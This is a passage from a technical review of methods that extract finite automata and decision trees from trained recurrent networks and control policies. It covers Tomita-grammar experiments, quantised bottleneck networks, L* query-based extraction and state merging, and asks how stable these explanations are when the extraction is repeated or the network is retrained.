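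No finite automaton can reproduce this system exactly. An automaton with $n$ states and no input must return to an earlier state within $n$ steps, and from then on repeats the same cycle. But from almost every starting point, the system's sequence of As and Bs never settles into a cycle.

The clustering procedure would return an automaton anyway. Suppose the experimenter uses two clusters, one on each side of 0.5. Over a long run, A and B are equally likely to come next, whichever came last. The counts in step 3 are therefore tied in the limit, and the largest count in each row depends on sampling noise. Repeated extractions could return any of four two-state machines, none of which describes the system.

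Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full region the network visits. This shows that a recurrent network can be chaotic, but not that training on a language makes it chaotic.

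His second objection is that the experimenter's choice of regions can change what kind of machine the system appears to be. He imagined a point moving around a circle at constant speed, with an observer who checks at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of a run of r's followed by a run of l's, over and over, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Across points with many different speeds, the possible sentences are

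$$r^n l^n, \quad r^n l^{n+1}, \quad r^{n+1} l^n \qquad (n > 0),$$

where $r^n$ means $n$ r's in a row. No DFA can recognise this language, because it would have to remember an unlimited number $n$ with a finite number of states. A context-free grammar, the next class up, can generate it. If the observer divides the same circle into three regions instead of two, the sentences have three runs of nearly equal length. That language is not even context-free and needs a more powerful class, the context-sensitive grammars. The motion of the points has not changed at all.

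This objection depends on pooling many speeds. At one fixed speed, two regions give at most three different sentences and three regions give at most seven, and a DFA can recognise any finite set of sentences. The example therefore doesn't show that changing $K$ for one network will move its description into another class, though it does show that the class can be a property of the description rather than the system. The four steps always return a finite automaton, so getting one is no evidence that the network works like one.

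This matters to someone who wants the automaton to explain the network, but Kolen conceded that it may not matter to an engineer who uses the network only to get a good automaton and then discards the network.

### The Tomita experiments

Wang and colleagues answered Kolen in 2017 with experiments on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that researchers have long used to test extraction:

| Grammar | Accepted strings |
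|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 |
| 3 | an even run of 0s follows every odd run of 1s |
| 4 | no 000 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 |
| 7 | a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty |

They used second-order networks, which update hidden unit $i$ by

$$H_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, H_j^t\, I_k^t\Big),$$

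where $g$ is a sigmoid function and $I_k^t$ is 1 if the symbol at step $t$ is number $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each symbol therefore selects its own matrix of weights, much as each symbol in a DFA has its own column in the transition table. This makes second-order networks unusually well suited to imitating a DFA.

For each grammar, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random initial hidden vectors, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the test strings. Wang and colleagues then extracted a DFA from each network with every $K$ from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per grammar. When $K$ was below 8, the DFAs for most grammars had low accuracy that varied widely between runs. With larger $K$, accuracy rose and the variance shrank. They concluded that extraction is stable and "very insensitive" to the initial conditions of the hidden layer.

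The success rates are less reassuring. A run counted as a success if the extracted DFA classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% on grammar 1, 50% on grammar 3, and 75% on average across the seven grammars. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rates and credits the plots to the earlier paper, so it appears to restate the original experiment rather than replicate it.

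Wang and colleagues blame many of the failures on the small values of $K$, but this only partly explains the failures on grammar 3. Of its 130 runs, 65 (50%) succeeded and 100 used a $K$ of at least 6. Even if all the successes were among those 100 runs, at least 35 of them failed.

The successful DFAs did not always match the true ones. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, the minimal DFAs have 5, 4 and 5 states, but the extracted ones had 6, 5 and 7. Wang and colleagues explain that the extra states enforce the minimum string length in the training data. The extracted DFAs therefore accept slightly different languages from the true ones, but they differ only on strings too short to appear in the test. An analyst could mistake the extra states for part of the grammar when they reflect the training sample.

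### How far the experiments answer Kolen

Kolen's first objection concerns whether two nearby hidden vectors in one trained network stay together. Wang and colleagues varied the initial hidden vector before training, so they compared ten different networks. Their result shows that training reaches a usable solution from many starting points, but it does not directly test Kolen's objection. It is indirect evidence that nearby vectors stay together, since a strongly chaotic network would be unlikely to yield a perfect DFA from any clustering.

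A more direct test is to disturb the hidden state and see where it goes. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, did this with networks trained with a little noise in their activation functions. The noise pushed the hidden units toward their extreme values, and the hidden vectors formed clusters that resembled the states of an automaton. The networks returned to these clusters after a random perturbation and stayed stable on arbitrarily long strings, so Kolen's first objection does not hold for networks like these.

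Marzouk suggests a mathematical reason why clustering often works. Let $f$ be the network's update for one symbol, and suppose that

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \leq L\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

for all hidden vectors $x$ and $y$. If $L$ is 0.9, two vectors that start 0.01 apart are at most 0.00005 apart after 50 steps. If $L$ is 1.1, the bound allows them to be more than 1 apart. But a network can't have $L$ below 1 everywhere and still remember anything for long, because all its hidden vectors would converge and the automaton would shrink to a single state. To learn grammar 5, a network has to remember indefinitely whether it has seen an even number of 0s. It therefore needs to pull vectors together within each cluster while keeping the clusters apart. Marzouk conjectures that finite automata approximate networks well when their weights are small in a suitable sense, but does not prove it.

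The Tomita experiments do not measure the effect of the extraction seed. Each of the 130 runs used a different combination of network and $K$, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeating k-means with new seeds on one network at one $K$. The 75% average therefore mixes variation between networks with variation due to $K$.

Their measure of success also compares the DFA with the grammar rather than the network. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested networks and their DFAs on strings of 200 symbols. On grammar 4, after 70 rounds of training, the network was perfect on short strings but classified fewer than 1% of the long ones correctly, while its DFA classified all of them correctly. Nearly every random string of that length contains 000, which the grammar forbids, so the network must have accepted almost all of them. The DFA's fidelity to the network on long strings was therefore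 below 1%. As Kolen conceded, such a DFA would serve an engineer who wanted a good recogniser for the grammar, but as an explanation of the network it hides the network's failure on long strings.

The 2018 follow-up did measure fidelity, but only in one trial per network and only on the ordinary test strings. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of four training strings, trained several types of network on the corrupted data, and extracted DFAs with $K = 20$. Most of these DFAs had a fidelity of at least 0.89. The exception was the MI-RNN, which multiplies the contributions of the input and the hidden state. Its DFA for grammar 7 had a fidelity of only 0.40, although the network was about 99% accurate. Fidelity improved as $K$ rose.

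Stability also depends on the type of network. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the 130-run design with simple recurrent networks, second-order networks, MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. On grammars 5 and 6, only the second-order networks and MI-RNNs produced any correct DFAs. This seriously limits the original reply, because recurrent policies usually use an LSTM or a GRU.

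However, some of those failures may be due to the cap on $K$. Muškardin and colleagues found that, of the four network types they tested, GRUs had the hidden states that were easiest to cluster. With $8n$ clusters, k-means was perfect for at least three quarters of the GRUs. For grammar 5, one of their languages, $8n$ is 32, about twice the maximum in the comparative study. The two studies also differed in training data and network size, so only rerunning the comparative study with a larger $K$ could show whether the cap caused any of the failures.

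### From languages to control policies

All these experiments had a known right answer. Wang and colleagues could see that $K = 5$ was too small because the DFA failed against the true grammar. As they acknowledge in the comparative study, a real-world data set may have no true DFA. Someone who extracts an automaton from a control policy can compare its actions with the teacher's, but can't check whether it has the right states.

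The teachers were also unusually good. Muškardin and colleagues tracked three networks during training and found that clusters became purer as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between accuracy and impurity of −0.87 to −0.96. A policy that has only approximately learned its task may have less orderly hidden states.

Some control tasks pose a harder problem because they require memory of a continuous quantity. In the version of CartPole that hides the cart's position, a hidden state that tracks the position would move along a continuous line, with no gaps to separate clusters. K-means would still cut the line into $K$ pieces, but the location of the cuts would depend on the sample and the seed.

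Step 3 would then introduce a serious error. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4, so ten equal pieces are each 0.48 wide. Suppose the cart drifts right by 0.02 per step. If its recorded positions are spread evenly within a piece, only about 4% of steps cross into the next one. The most frequent transition is therefore to stay in the same piece, so the extracted automaton keeps the cart there forever while the real cart runs off the track. Crossing would be more frequent than staying only if each piece were narrower than 0.04, which takes more than 120 pieces for position alone. With ten pieces, the automaton would match the teacher on the cart's piece in 96% of single steps, and every new sample would probably reproduce the same error.

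## Automata from control policies and from queries

K-means clusters the hidden states without checking whether the policy would still work using only the resulting clusters. Koul and colleagues put the discrete codes inside the policy, so they can run the quantised policy and measure how much reward it loses. Query-based extraction starts from the network's outputs and splits the hidden states only when the outputs require it. Both methods can recover exactly the right machine on small problems, but can return very different machines when the policy is complicated or the run stops early.

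### Quantised bottleneck networks

A quantised bottleneck network is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1. If $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the output is

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantise}(E(x))).$$

Each unit in the bottleneck is rounded to one of three values, so 4 units give $3^4 = 81$ possible codes and 64 units give about $3 \times 10^{30}$, of which a policy visits only a tiny share. The rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure ignores it when computing gradients.

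The whole extraction has five steps:

1. Run the teacher and record its observation features and hidden states.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states.
3. Insert both into the recurrent network, so that everything it observes or remembers passes through a discrete code.
4. If the reward drops, fine-tune the quantised network to match the teacher's action probabilities.
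5. Run the result, fill in a table of transitions between codes, and minimise the machine.

The recorded episodes and the starting weights of both autoencoders are sources of randomness. For Atari games, the episodes include 30% random actions to make the data more varied. Fine-tuning adds more randomness, and the final machine describes the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with known answers. In their Mode Counter tasks, the agent has to name which of four hidden modes is active at each step. The Tracker version requires it to use some observations and count steps between them, and the smallest correct machine has ten states. Four combinations of bottleneck sizes gave these results:

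| Hidden-state units | Observation units | States before minimisation | States after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 58 | 50 | 98% |
| 4 | 8 | 23 | 10 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 91 | 10 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 85 | 10 | 100% |

The three perfect machines differed almost fourfold in size before minimisation but had the same number of states afterwards, while the imperfect one still had 50. The fifth Tomita grammar shows the same effect. With 16 hidden-state units, the extracted machine was perfect and had four states after minimisation, while with 8 units it was 96% accurate and had 115. Minimisation removed the variation between codes only when the quantised policy behaved perfectly.

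For six Atari games, Koul and colleagues had no correct machine to compare with. They used 64 or 128 hidden-state units and 100 or 400 observation units. The ranges below cover all four combinations:

| Game | Teacher's score | Machine's score | States before | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
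| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Larger bottlenecks did not reliably give larger machines or better scores. In Boxing, the smallest and largest bottlenecks both gave 1,173 states before minimisation. The best Space Invaders machine came from the largest bottleneck and had the fewest states after minimisation, while the best Breakout machine came from the smallest. Much of the loss in Breakout comes from one rare event, when the player has cleared the first board and must press "fire" to continue. The machines never press it, so the game times out.

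Koul and colleagues report one extraction per setting and no repeated seeds. The ranges therefore combine the effects of bottleneck size and chance, and cannot be used to estimate how much two runs at the same size would differ.

The Bowling machines show that some of the variation reflects real differences in behaviour. Each machine has only one observation symbol, so it outputs a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. After minimisation, the machines with 64 hidden-state units have 33 states and those with 128 have 24. Since a fixed sequence has a unique smallest machine, machines of the two sizes must output different actions at some step, even though both score 60.

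### Do minimised machines mislead?

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object to the last step of the method. They found that a single state in a minimised machine often covered game situations that a person would see as unrelated, so it was very hard to say what the state was for. In Boxing, for example, screens where the agent is hitting its opponent and screens where the opponent is hitting the agent led out of the same state.

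The gaps in the transition table explain how this can happen. Suppose a policy pushes left twice, then right, and repeats this forever in a deterministic game. The recorded machine has three states:

| State | Action | Recorded observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | a | 2 |
| 2 | left | b | 3 |
| 3 | right | c | 1 |

Each state has only one successor, so the record gives no evidence that the observations matter. But the table has no entry for state 1 after b or for state 2 after a. States 1 and 2 have the same action and no conflicting entries, so a minimisation algorithm that treats blanks as free choices can merge them. The merged state returns to itself on a and moves to state 3 on b. A reader of this smaller machine would conclude that the policy uses the observation to decide when to push right.

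The Atari machines have far more blanks than this. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and 1,270 observation codes, so its table has 1.6 million cells, and the recorded transitions fill about one in a thousand. The observation affected the next state in none of the original states, but in all 19 states of the minimised machine.

Danesh and colleagues describe the minimised machines as logically equivalent to the originals, but with so many blanks, the machines can be equivalent only on transitions that occurred. Their scores are consistent with this. In the deterministic Atari games, every minimised machine matched the original's score exactly. In LunarLander, where each episode is different, the two minimised machines scored 15 and 58 points less than the originals, though some of the difference may be noise between test episodes.

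Danesh and colleagues instead keep the original machine and simplify how it is drawn. They replace each chain of states without branches with a single arrow labelled with its length, and merge parallel arrows between the same two states. They unroll loops that the policy goes around only once into the chain. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They then test whether each decision matters by deleting one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sending the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score does not drop, the branch stays deleted. They call this functional pruning, and unlike minimisation, it can change the policy's actions.

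In the Pong case study, the diagram of a 384-state machine had only one decision point, which the policy reached once per round and which led into three loops. The screens that sent it into different loops differed only by a tiny shift in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The machine still scored 21 after pruning removed every branch but one, so a fixed sequence of actions is enough to win.

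Koul and colleagues had interpreted their Pong machine in almost the opposite way. A given observation always leads to the same state, whatever the previous state, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory. Both descriptions can fit a deterministic game, because the step count can be inferred from the screen and the screen from the step count. The two studies trained separate networks, so this isn't repeated extraction from one teacher, but it does show how much an analyst's account of a policy can depend on which simplification comes last.

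On the simpler control tasks, both kinds of simplification removed most of the variation in size:

| Task | Bottleneck units | Original states | After pruning | After minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 and 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CartPole | 8 and 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 4 and 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 8 and 8 | 42 | 4 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 32 and 32 | 1,426 | 1,387 | 41 |
| LunarLander | 32 and 64 | 1,389 | 1,321 | 19 |

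One of the pruned CartPole machines is easy to read. It pushes left until the pole's angular velocity turns positive, then switches to a state that pushes right. However, two machines with the same number of states may have different transitions. Danesh and colleagues do not repeat any setting with new seeds either.

Pruning also failed on LunarLander, where it removed almost none of the states. Randomised Atari games were harder still because different episodes mostly visited different states, so a new batch of episodes would probably give a largely different machine.

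### A controller with continuous actions

In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) applied the bottleneck method to an underwater platform that has to hold its position against waves. The disturbances are up to 50% stronger than its thrusters, and their amplitude, period and phase change from episode to episode. The teacher is a recurrent network that outputs continuous thrust along three axes, so Lu and Liu had to quantise the actions as well.

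They chose the bottleneck sizes by trial and error. With three units for the action, the penalty for straying from the target nearly doubled. With four, it rose by only about 10%. They also changed how the hidden-state autoencoder learns. In a recurrent network the reconstruction goes back in at the next step, so small errors can build up. Their loss therefore includes a second pass through the autoencoder $b$:

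$$L = \lVert h_t - b(h_t)\rVert + 10\,\lVert h_t - b(b(h_t))\rVert.$$

They report that this gave a more stable controller than the original training method did. "Stable" here means that the controller runs reliably. They did not test whether the extracted structure repeats.

The fully quantised controller lost about 12% of the reward. In 400 episodes of 200 steps, it visited 16,931 distinct hidden codes and 15,619 distinct observation codes. A transition table with one cell for each pair of these codes has 264 million cells, and the 80,000 steps can fill at most 0.03% of them. Minimisation reduced the hidden codes to 114 states, or 91 according to another passage of the paper, but the machine was still too large to read.

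Lu and Liu then kept only the states that at least 17 of 20 episodes visited, which left six. One was the starting state, and each of the other five used full thrust on all three axes. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the controller settled into a cycle among these states, in time with the waves. This summary is useful, but a new sample of episodes may give a different list of key states. A state that 80% of all episodes visit would meet the threshold in about 41% of samples, so several such states could appear in one summary and be missing from the next.

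More recent work avoids codes. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues train a recurrent policy, treat it as a black box, and build a finite controller from sampled behaviour. They use either Alergia, an algorithm that learns automata from samples, or a second network trained to imitate the policy with a limited number of memory states. Because they have an exact model of the environment, they can calculate the controller's expected reward instead of estimating it from test episodes. This would remove one source of noise when comparing two extractions. However, the controllers are stochastic, so the uniqueness result for minimal DFAs does not apply.

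### Extraction by queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* uses L*, which Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a DFA from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton and asks for a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton and the network classify differently.

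The language without three 0s in a row shows how this works. L* begins with the empty string and finds that the network accepts it, along with "0" and "1". So far one state is enough, and L* proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample is 000. In a common version of the algorithm, L* then adds the endings of this string as tests and fills in a table:

| String so far | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 00 |
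|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

All four rows are different, so the automaton needs four states. Every other string has one of these rows. For example, "001" has the same row as the empty string, so reading a 1 after two 0s leads back to the first state. One counterexample was enough to recover the correct DFA, including the two states that k-means can merge when it has too few clusters.

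The membership queries are easy, since the experimenter only has to run the network. The equivalence query is the difficult part because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues handle it by building a second, rougher automaton from the hidden states. At first, all hidden vectors belong to one region. The program explores the network and the proposed DFA side by side, trying strings in order of length, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

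- The network and the DFA classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the DFA.
- Two strings reach the same region of hidden states but different states of the DFA. The program finds an ending that the DFA treats differently after each string, and runs the network on both extended strings. If the DFA is wrong about one, that string is a counterexample. If the DFA is right about both, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

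The search ends when it finds no more conflicts. The first split is deliberately aggressive, but each later split adds only one region, so the number of clusters need not be chosen in advance.

### When a query run repeats

If the search finishes with a DFA that matches the network on every string, that DFA is the minimal one for the network's language, which is unique. The order of the counterexamples and the random seed can therefore affect how long the search takes but not which DFA it returns.

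This is a stronger guarantee than any clustering method offers, but the search can end too early. Weiss and colleagues point out that the DFA and the rough automaton can agree without either one matching the network. In one run, the program accepted a two-state DFA for a network trained on a five-state language. The three DFAs in that group had an average fidelity of about 93% on strings of length 10, so if the other two were perfect, this one matched the network on about 79% of those strings.

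Their main test used random languages whose minimal DFAs have ten states over an alphabet of three letters. They trained three networks of each type and size, each on a different language, and stopped any extraction after 30 seconds:

| Network and hidden size | States in the three extracted DFAs | Runs that hit the time limit | Lowest average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 3 | 99.8% |
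| GRU, 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 0 | 99.9% |
| GRU, 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 99.9% |
| LSTM, 50 | 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 99.9% |
| LSTM, 100 | 10, 10, 11 | 1 | 99.9% |
| LSTM, 500 | 10, 9, 10 | 3 | 92.3% |

The last column gives the lowest of five averages, one for the training strings and one for each of four lengths of random strings, up to 1,000. The study covered 54 random languages, including easier ones with five states, and 36 extractions recovered exactly the language the network was trained on.

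The DFA with 155 states shows how little fidelity reveals about structure. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs separate it from all the others, so an unfinished DFA can't have more states than the network's language requires. The network that gave 155 states must therefore have learned a much more complicated language than its ten-state target, although the two rarely differ on random strings. The other unfinished DFAs might also have grown with more time.

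### Time limits, counterexamples and irregular networks

When extraction has a time limit, the result depends on when the search stops. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters mixed in. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for that language. 85 seconds later, the program found that the network also accepts "aca11", which is not in the language. When the run stopped at 400 seconds, the DFA had 118 states. With a one-minute limit, an experimenter would have reported a small automaton and a network that had learned the language perfectly. Since the limit is in seconds, a faster computer could also lead to a different DFA for the same network.

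The choice of counterexamples matters for the same reason. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the DFA much larger without making it generalise well, so their program always returns the shortest one available. They also compared their search with random sampling on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. L* and the 400-second limit were the same in both cases:

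| Network | Search for counterexamples | Deepest nesting the DFA handles | Fidelity on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden-state regions | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden-state regions | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

This comparison keeps the teacher fixed, so the difference comes entirely from the search. It also uses a non-regular language, which no DFA can recognise because its parentheses can nest to any depth. In this experiment, each counterexample extended the DFA to one more level of nesting. If a network had truly learned the rule, the search would never finish on its own, and the size of the extracted DFA would depend only on when the search was stopped.

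Networks that have learned a regular language badly cause similar problems. An LSTM trained on simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @. After about three minutes, L* had built a DFA with 134 states that did barely better than guessing on the training strings. This is a serious limitation for control, because a policy that has only approximately learned its task may have no small automaton that matches it exactly.

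L* is also difficult to apply to robot policies because it needs a finite alphabet and a robot's observations are continuous. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) learns automata from a robot's camera images and movements with L*-style queries, after a clustering phase that produces the symbols. In a small grid example, the method can skip this phase and use the grid positions as symbols. Counterexamples then add states where paths divide, and two paths that meet again lead to one shared state. When clustering is necessary, L*'s guarantee applies only once the clusters are fixed, so two runs with different clusters could still return different automata.

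Transformers raise a related problem because they have no hidden state that passes from step to step. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine, then applies L* to that machine. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) criticises a method that trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, because the resulting DFA describes the imitator, and instead queries the transformer directly. This helps repeatability, since training a new imitator in each run would introduce new random weights before extraction started.

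### State merging

State merging requires neither equivalence queries nor a preset number of clusters. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis start with a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of the sampled strings. For example, the strings "ab" and "aa" give states for the empty string, "a", "ab" and "aa". Each state is labelled with the network's decision and hidden vector for that prefix. The algorithm then merges two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and the cosine similarity of their vectors is above $1 - \kappa$. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton classify strings that were not in the sample. A final minimisation removes redundant states.

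The threshold $\kappa$ has a large effect on the extracted automaton. For the language that repeats "ab", $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to two. A low threshold is therefore safer, because minimisation can merge redundant states but can't separate states that were wrongly merged.

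The order of the mergers can also affect the extracted automaton. A merged state keeps the vector of only one of its two members, and this vector determines what it can merge with next. Suppose states A and B are similar enough to merge, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. Then whichever of A and C absorbs B first keeps its own vector, and the other stays separate. Merrill and Tsilivis expect no problem in practice when the threshold is strict, since states that pass it have nearly identical vectors. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which two input sequences count as the same state once their hidden vectors coincide, so there is no threshold or order to choose.

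Unlike the bottleneck studies, Merrill and Tsilivis also repeated the extraction from a trained network with different samples. For each of the seven Tomita languages, they drew 300 strings with each of five random seeds. All five runs returned the correct DFA on the first six languages, but only three did on the seventh, although average accuracy there was 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters was also correct on the first six, but on the seventh its accuracy averaged 57% with a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, so its failure was highly repeatable.

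Extraction worked better with more data and with longer training of the teacher network. The method needed about 25 strings to find the correct DFA for the fifth language. For the seventh, it first found the minimal DFA at 135 strings but still failed on some samples of 500. On the sixth language, it needed far fewer strings to find the correct DFA from a network trained for 20 epochs than from one trained for 2, though both were already perfect on the development set. Before minimisation, the automata from longer-trained networks also tended to have fewer states, which suggests that training continues to bring equivalent hidden states closer together after accuracy stops improving.

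With only five seeds, the perfect results on six languages don't rule out occasional failures, because a method that fails in one run out of five would still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time. The languages are also very small, with at most four states in the DFAs that Merrill and Tsilivis extracted, and the networks had learned the languages perfectly. This is still the clearest repeated-seed evidence for any of the automaton methods here, but it comes from string recognition. The published results for the Atari and control policies compare bottleneck sizes but don't measure the effect of the seed.

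## What changes when the network is retrained

A tree extracted after retraining may differ from the old one because the network changed, the extraction varied, or both. The old and retrained networks may choose the same actions but compute them differently, earn the same reward with different actions, or agree on the states they visit but disagree elsewhere.

### Identical behaviour with different internals

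Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for networks that behave identically but differ internally. They used one environment, in which a taxi must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The state has ten whole-number features, including the taxi's coordinates, its fuel and the number of finished jobs. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 networks to copy its actions, each from a different random seed.

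Test episodes can't prove that two networks behave identically, because new passengers appear at random and a rare difference may not show up. Gross and colleagues therefore used model checking, which computes a system's possible behaviour exactly. Starting from the initial state, the program runs the network to get its action, adds every state that can follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. This gives a Markov chain, which lists the reachable states and the probability of each move between them.

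The 100 networks fell into ten groups, with identical chains within each group. The largest group had 82 networks, all of which completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 networks did not reliably complete them.

Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten features for each of the 82 networks by saliency, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in a feature. They list 21 networks that share a ranking with at least one other network, and these have nine different rankings among them. If the list is complete, the other 61 networks each had a unique ranking, for a total of 70 different rankings.

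The nine listed rankings are fairly similar. All have the same top five features, with "done" (whether the episode is over) first and the passenger feature fifth. Only the order of fuel and the taxi's two coordinates, which fill the places between, varies. Many of these differences may reflect near-ties, like those between splits in a tree, though the 61 unlisted networks may differ more.

Saliency is also a doubtful guide to what determines the actions. The "done" feature presumably has the same value whenever the taxi still has to act, so it can't explain why the taxi goes north in one state and east in another. It can still rank first because saliency measures how the network would respond if the feature changed, even though it never changes in those states.

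### Agreement only on visited states

The identical chains cover only the states that the taxi can reach during five jobs. Gross and colleagues took five networks with identical chains and different rankings, and calculated the probability that each would complete a longer task:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
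| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

None of the five networks could complete nine jobs, while the optimal policy always completed ten. A tree extracted from five-job episodes could therefore describe them all perfectly without showing that network 3 fails half the time on the sixth job.

Gross and colleagues conclude that the internal differences show up when the environment changes. But they don't report the same test for networks that share a ranking, which might diverge just as much. The experiment shows that networks that behave identically in one task can diverge in a longer one, but it doesn't show that differences in saliency predict which networks will diverge.

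### The same score with different behaviour

The taxi networks all learned from the same data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each network generates its own data, so two networks can end up in very different parts of the state space. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. They started each agent from states in the middle of other agents' high-scoring episodes and counted how often the robot fell.

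The table compares agents that differ only in their training seed. PPO and SAC are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Robot | Algorithm | Failures from the agent's own states | Failures from other agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |

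Each Humanoid agent tended to hold the robot's upper body in one posture, which differed between agents. A plot of the states that six of these agents visited showed almost no overlap between them. The Ant robot has four legs and is harder to tip over, which may explain its low failure rates.

A tree extracted from one Humanoid agent would need thresholds that suit that agent's posture, so faithful trees from two agents ought to differ. It is also hard to measure how well the trees agree, because any state that one agent visits is likely to be unlike those the other visits.

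Recurrent networks vary in similar ways. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering bits and tracking a position. They used 50 seeds per setting and stopped training at about the same loss. They then compared the networks' errors on longer trials, the dynamics of their hidden states, and their weights. For the recurrent weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, they used the distance

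$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P \rVert_F,$$

where $P$ renumbers the hidden units and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The minimum is necessary because renumbering the units changes the matrix but not what the network computes.

On harder tasks, the networks' hidden dynamics were more alike and their errors on longer trials varied less, but their weights differed more. Larger networks varied less in all three respects. Differences in weights are therefore a poor predictor of whether two networks will yield different automata, because the extraction depends on how the hidden states change.

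Retrained teachers may also form clusters instead of varying smoothly. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on the same task reached qualitatively different solutions. Tests beyond the training range exposed these differences, but only a handful of mechanisms produced them. If retrained policies behave like this, their automata could fall into a few distinct groups, and an average distance between them would hide the grouping.

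### What an extractor can detect

Whether an extracted model reflects internal differences depends on what information the extractor uses. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews a standard distinction between "pedagogical" methods, which use only a network's outputs, and "decompositional" methods, which extract rules from its individual units. TREPAN uses only outputs, whereas clustering a recurrent network's hidden vectors uses its internal states.

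Suppose two teachers, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, choose the same action in every state of some set $R$, and an output-only extractor draws all its states from $R$. With the same states, settings $\lambda$ and extraction seed $r$, it receives the same list of labelled states from both teachers. It therefore returns the same model:

$$E(\pi_1, D, \lambda, r) = E(\pi_2, D, \lambda, r).$$

If the 82 taxi networks choose the same action in every reachable state, they would all give the same tree, even if their saliency rankings differ. Changing the extraction seed along with the network might give different trees, but only because of the extraction.

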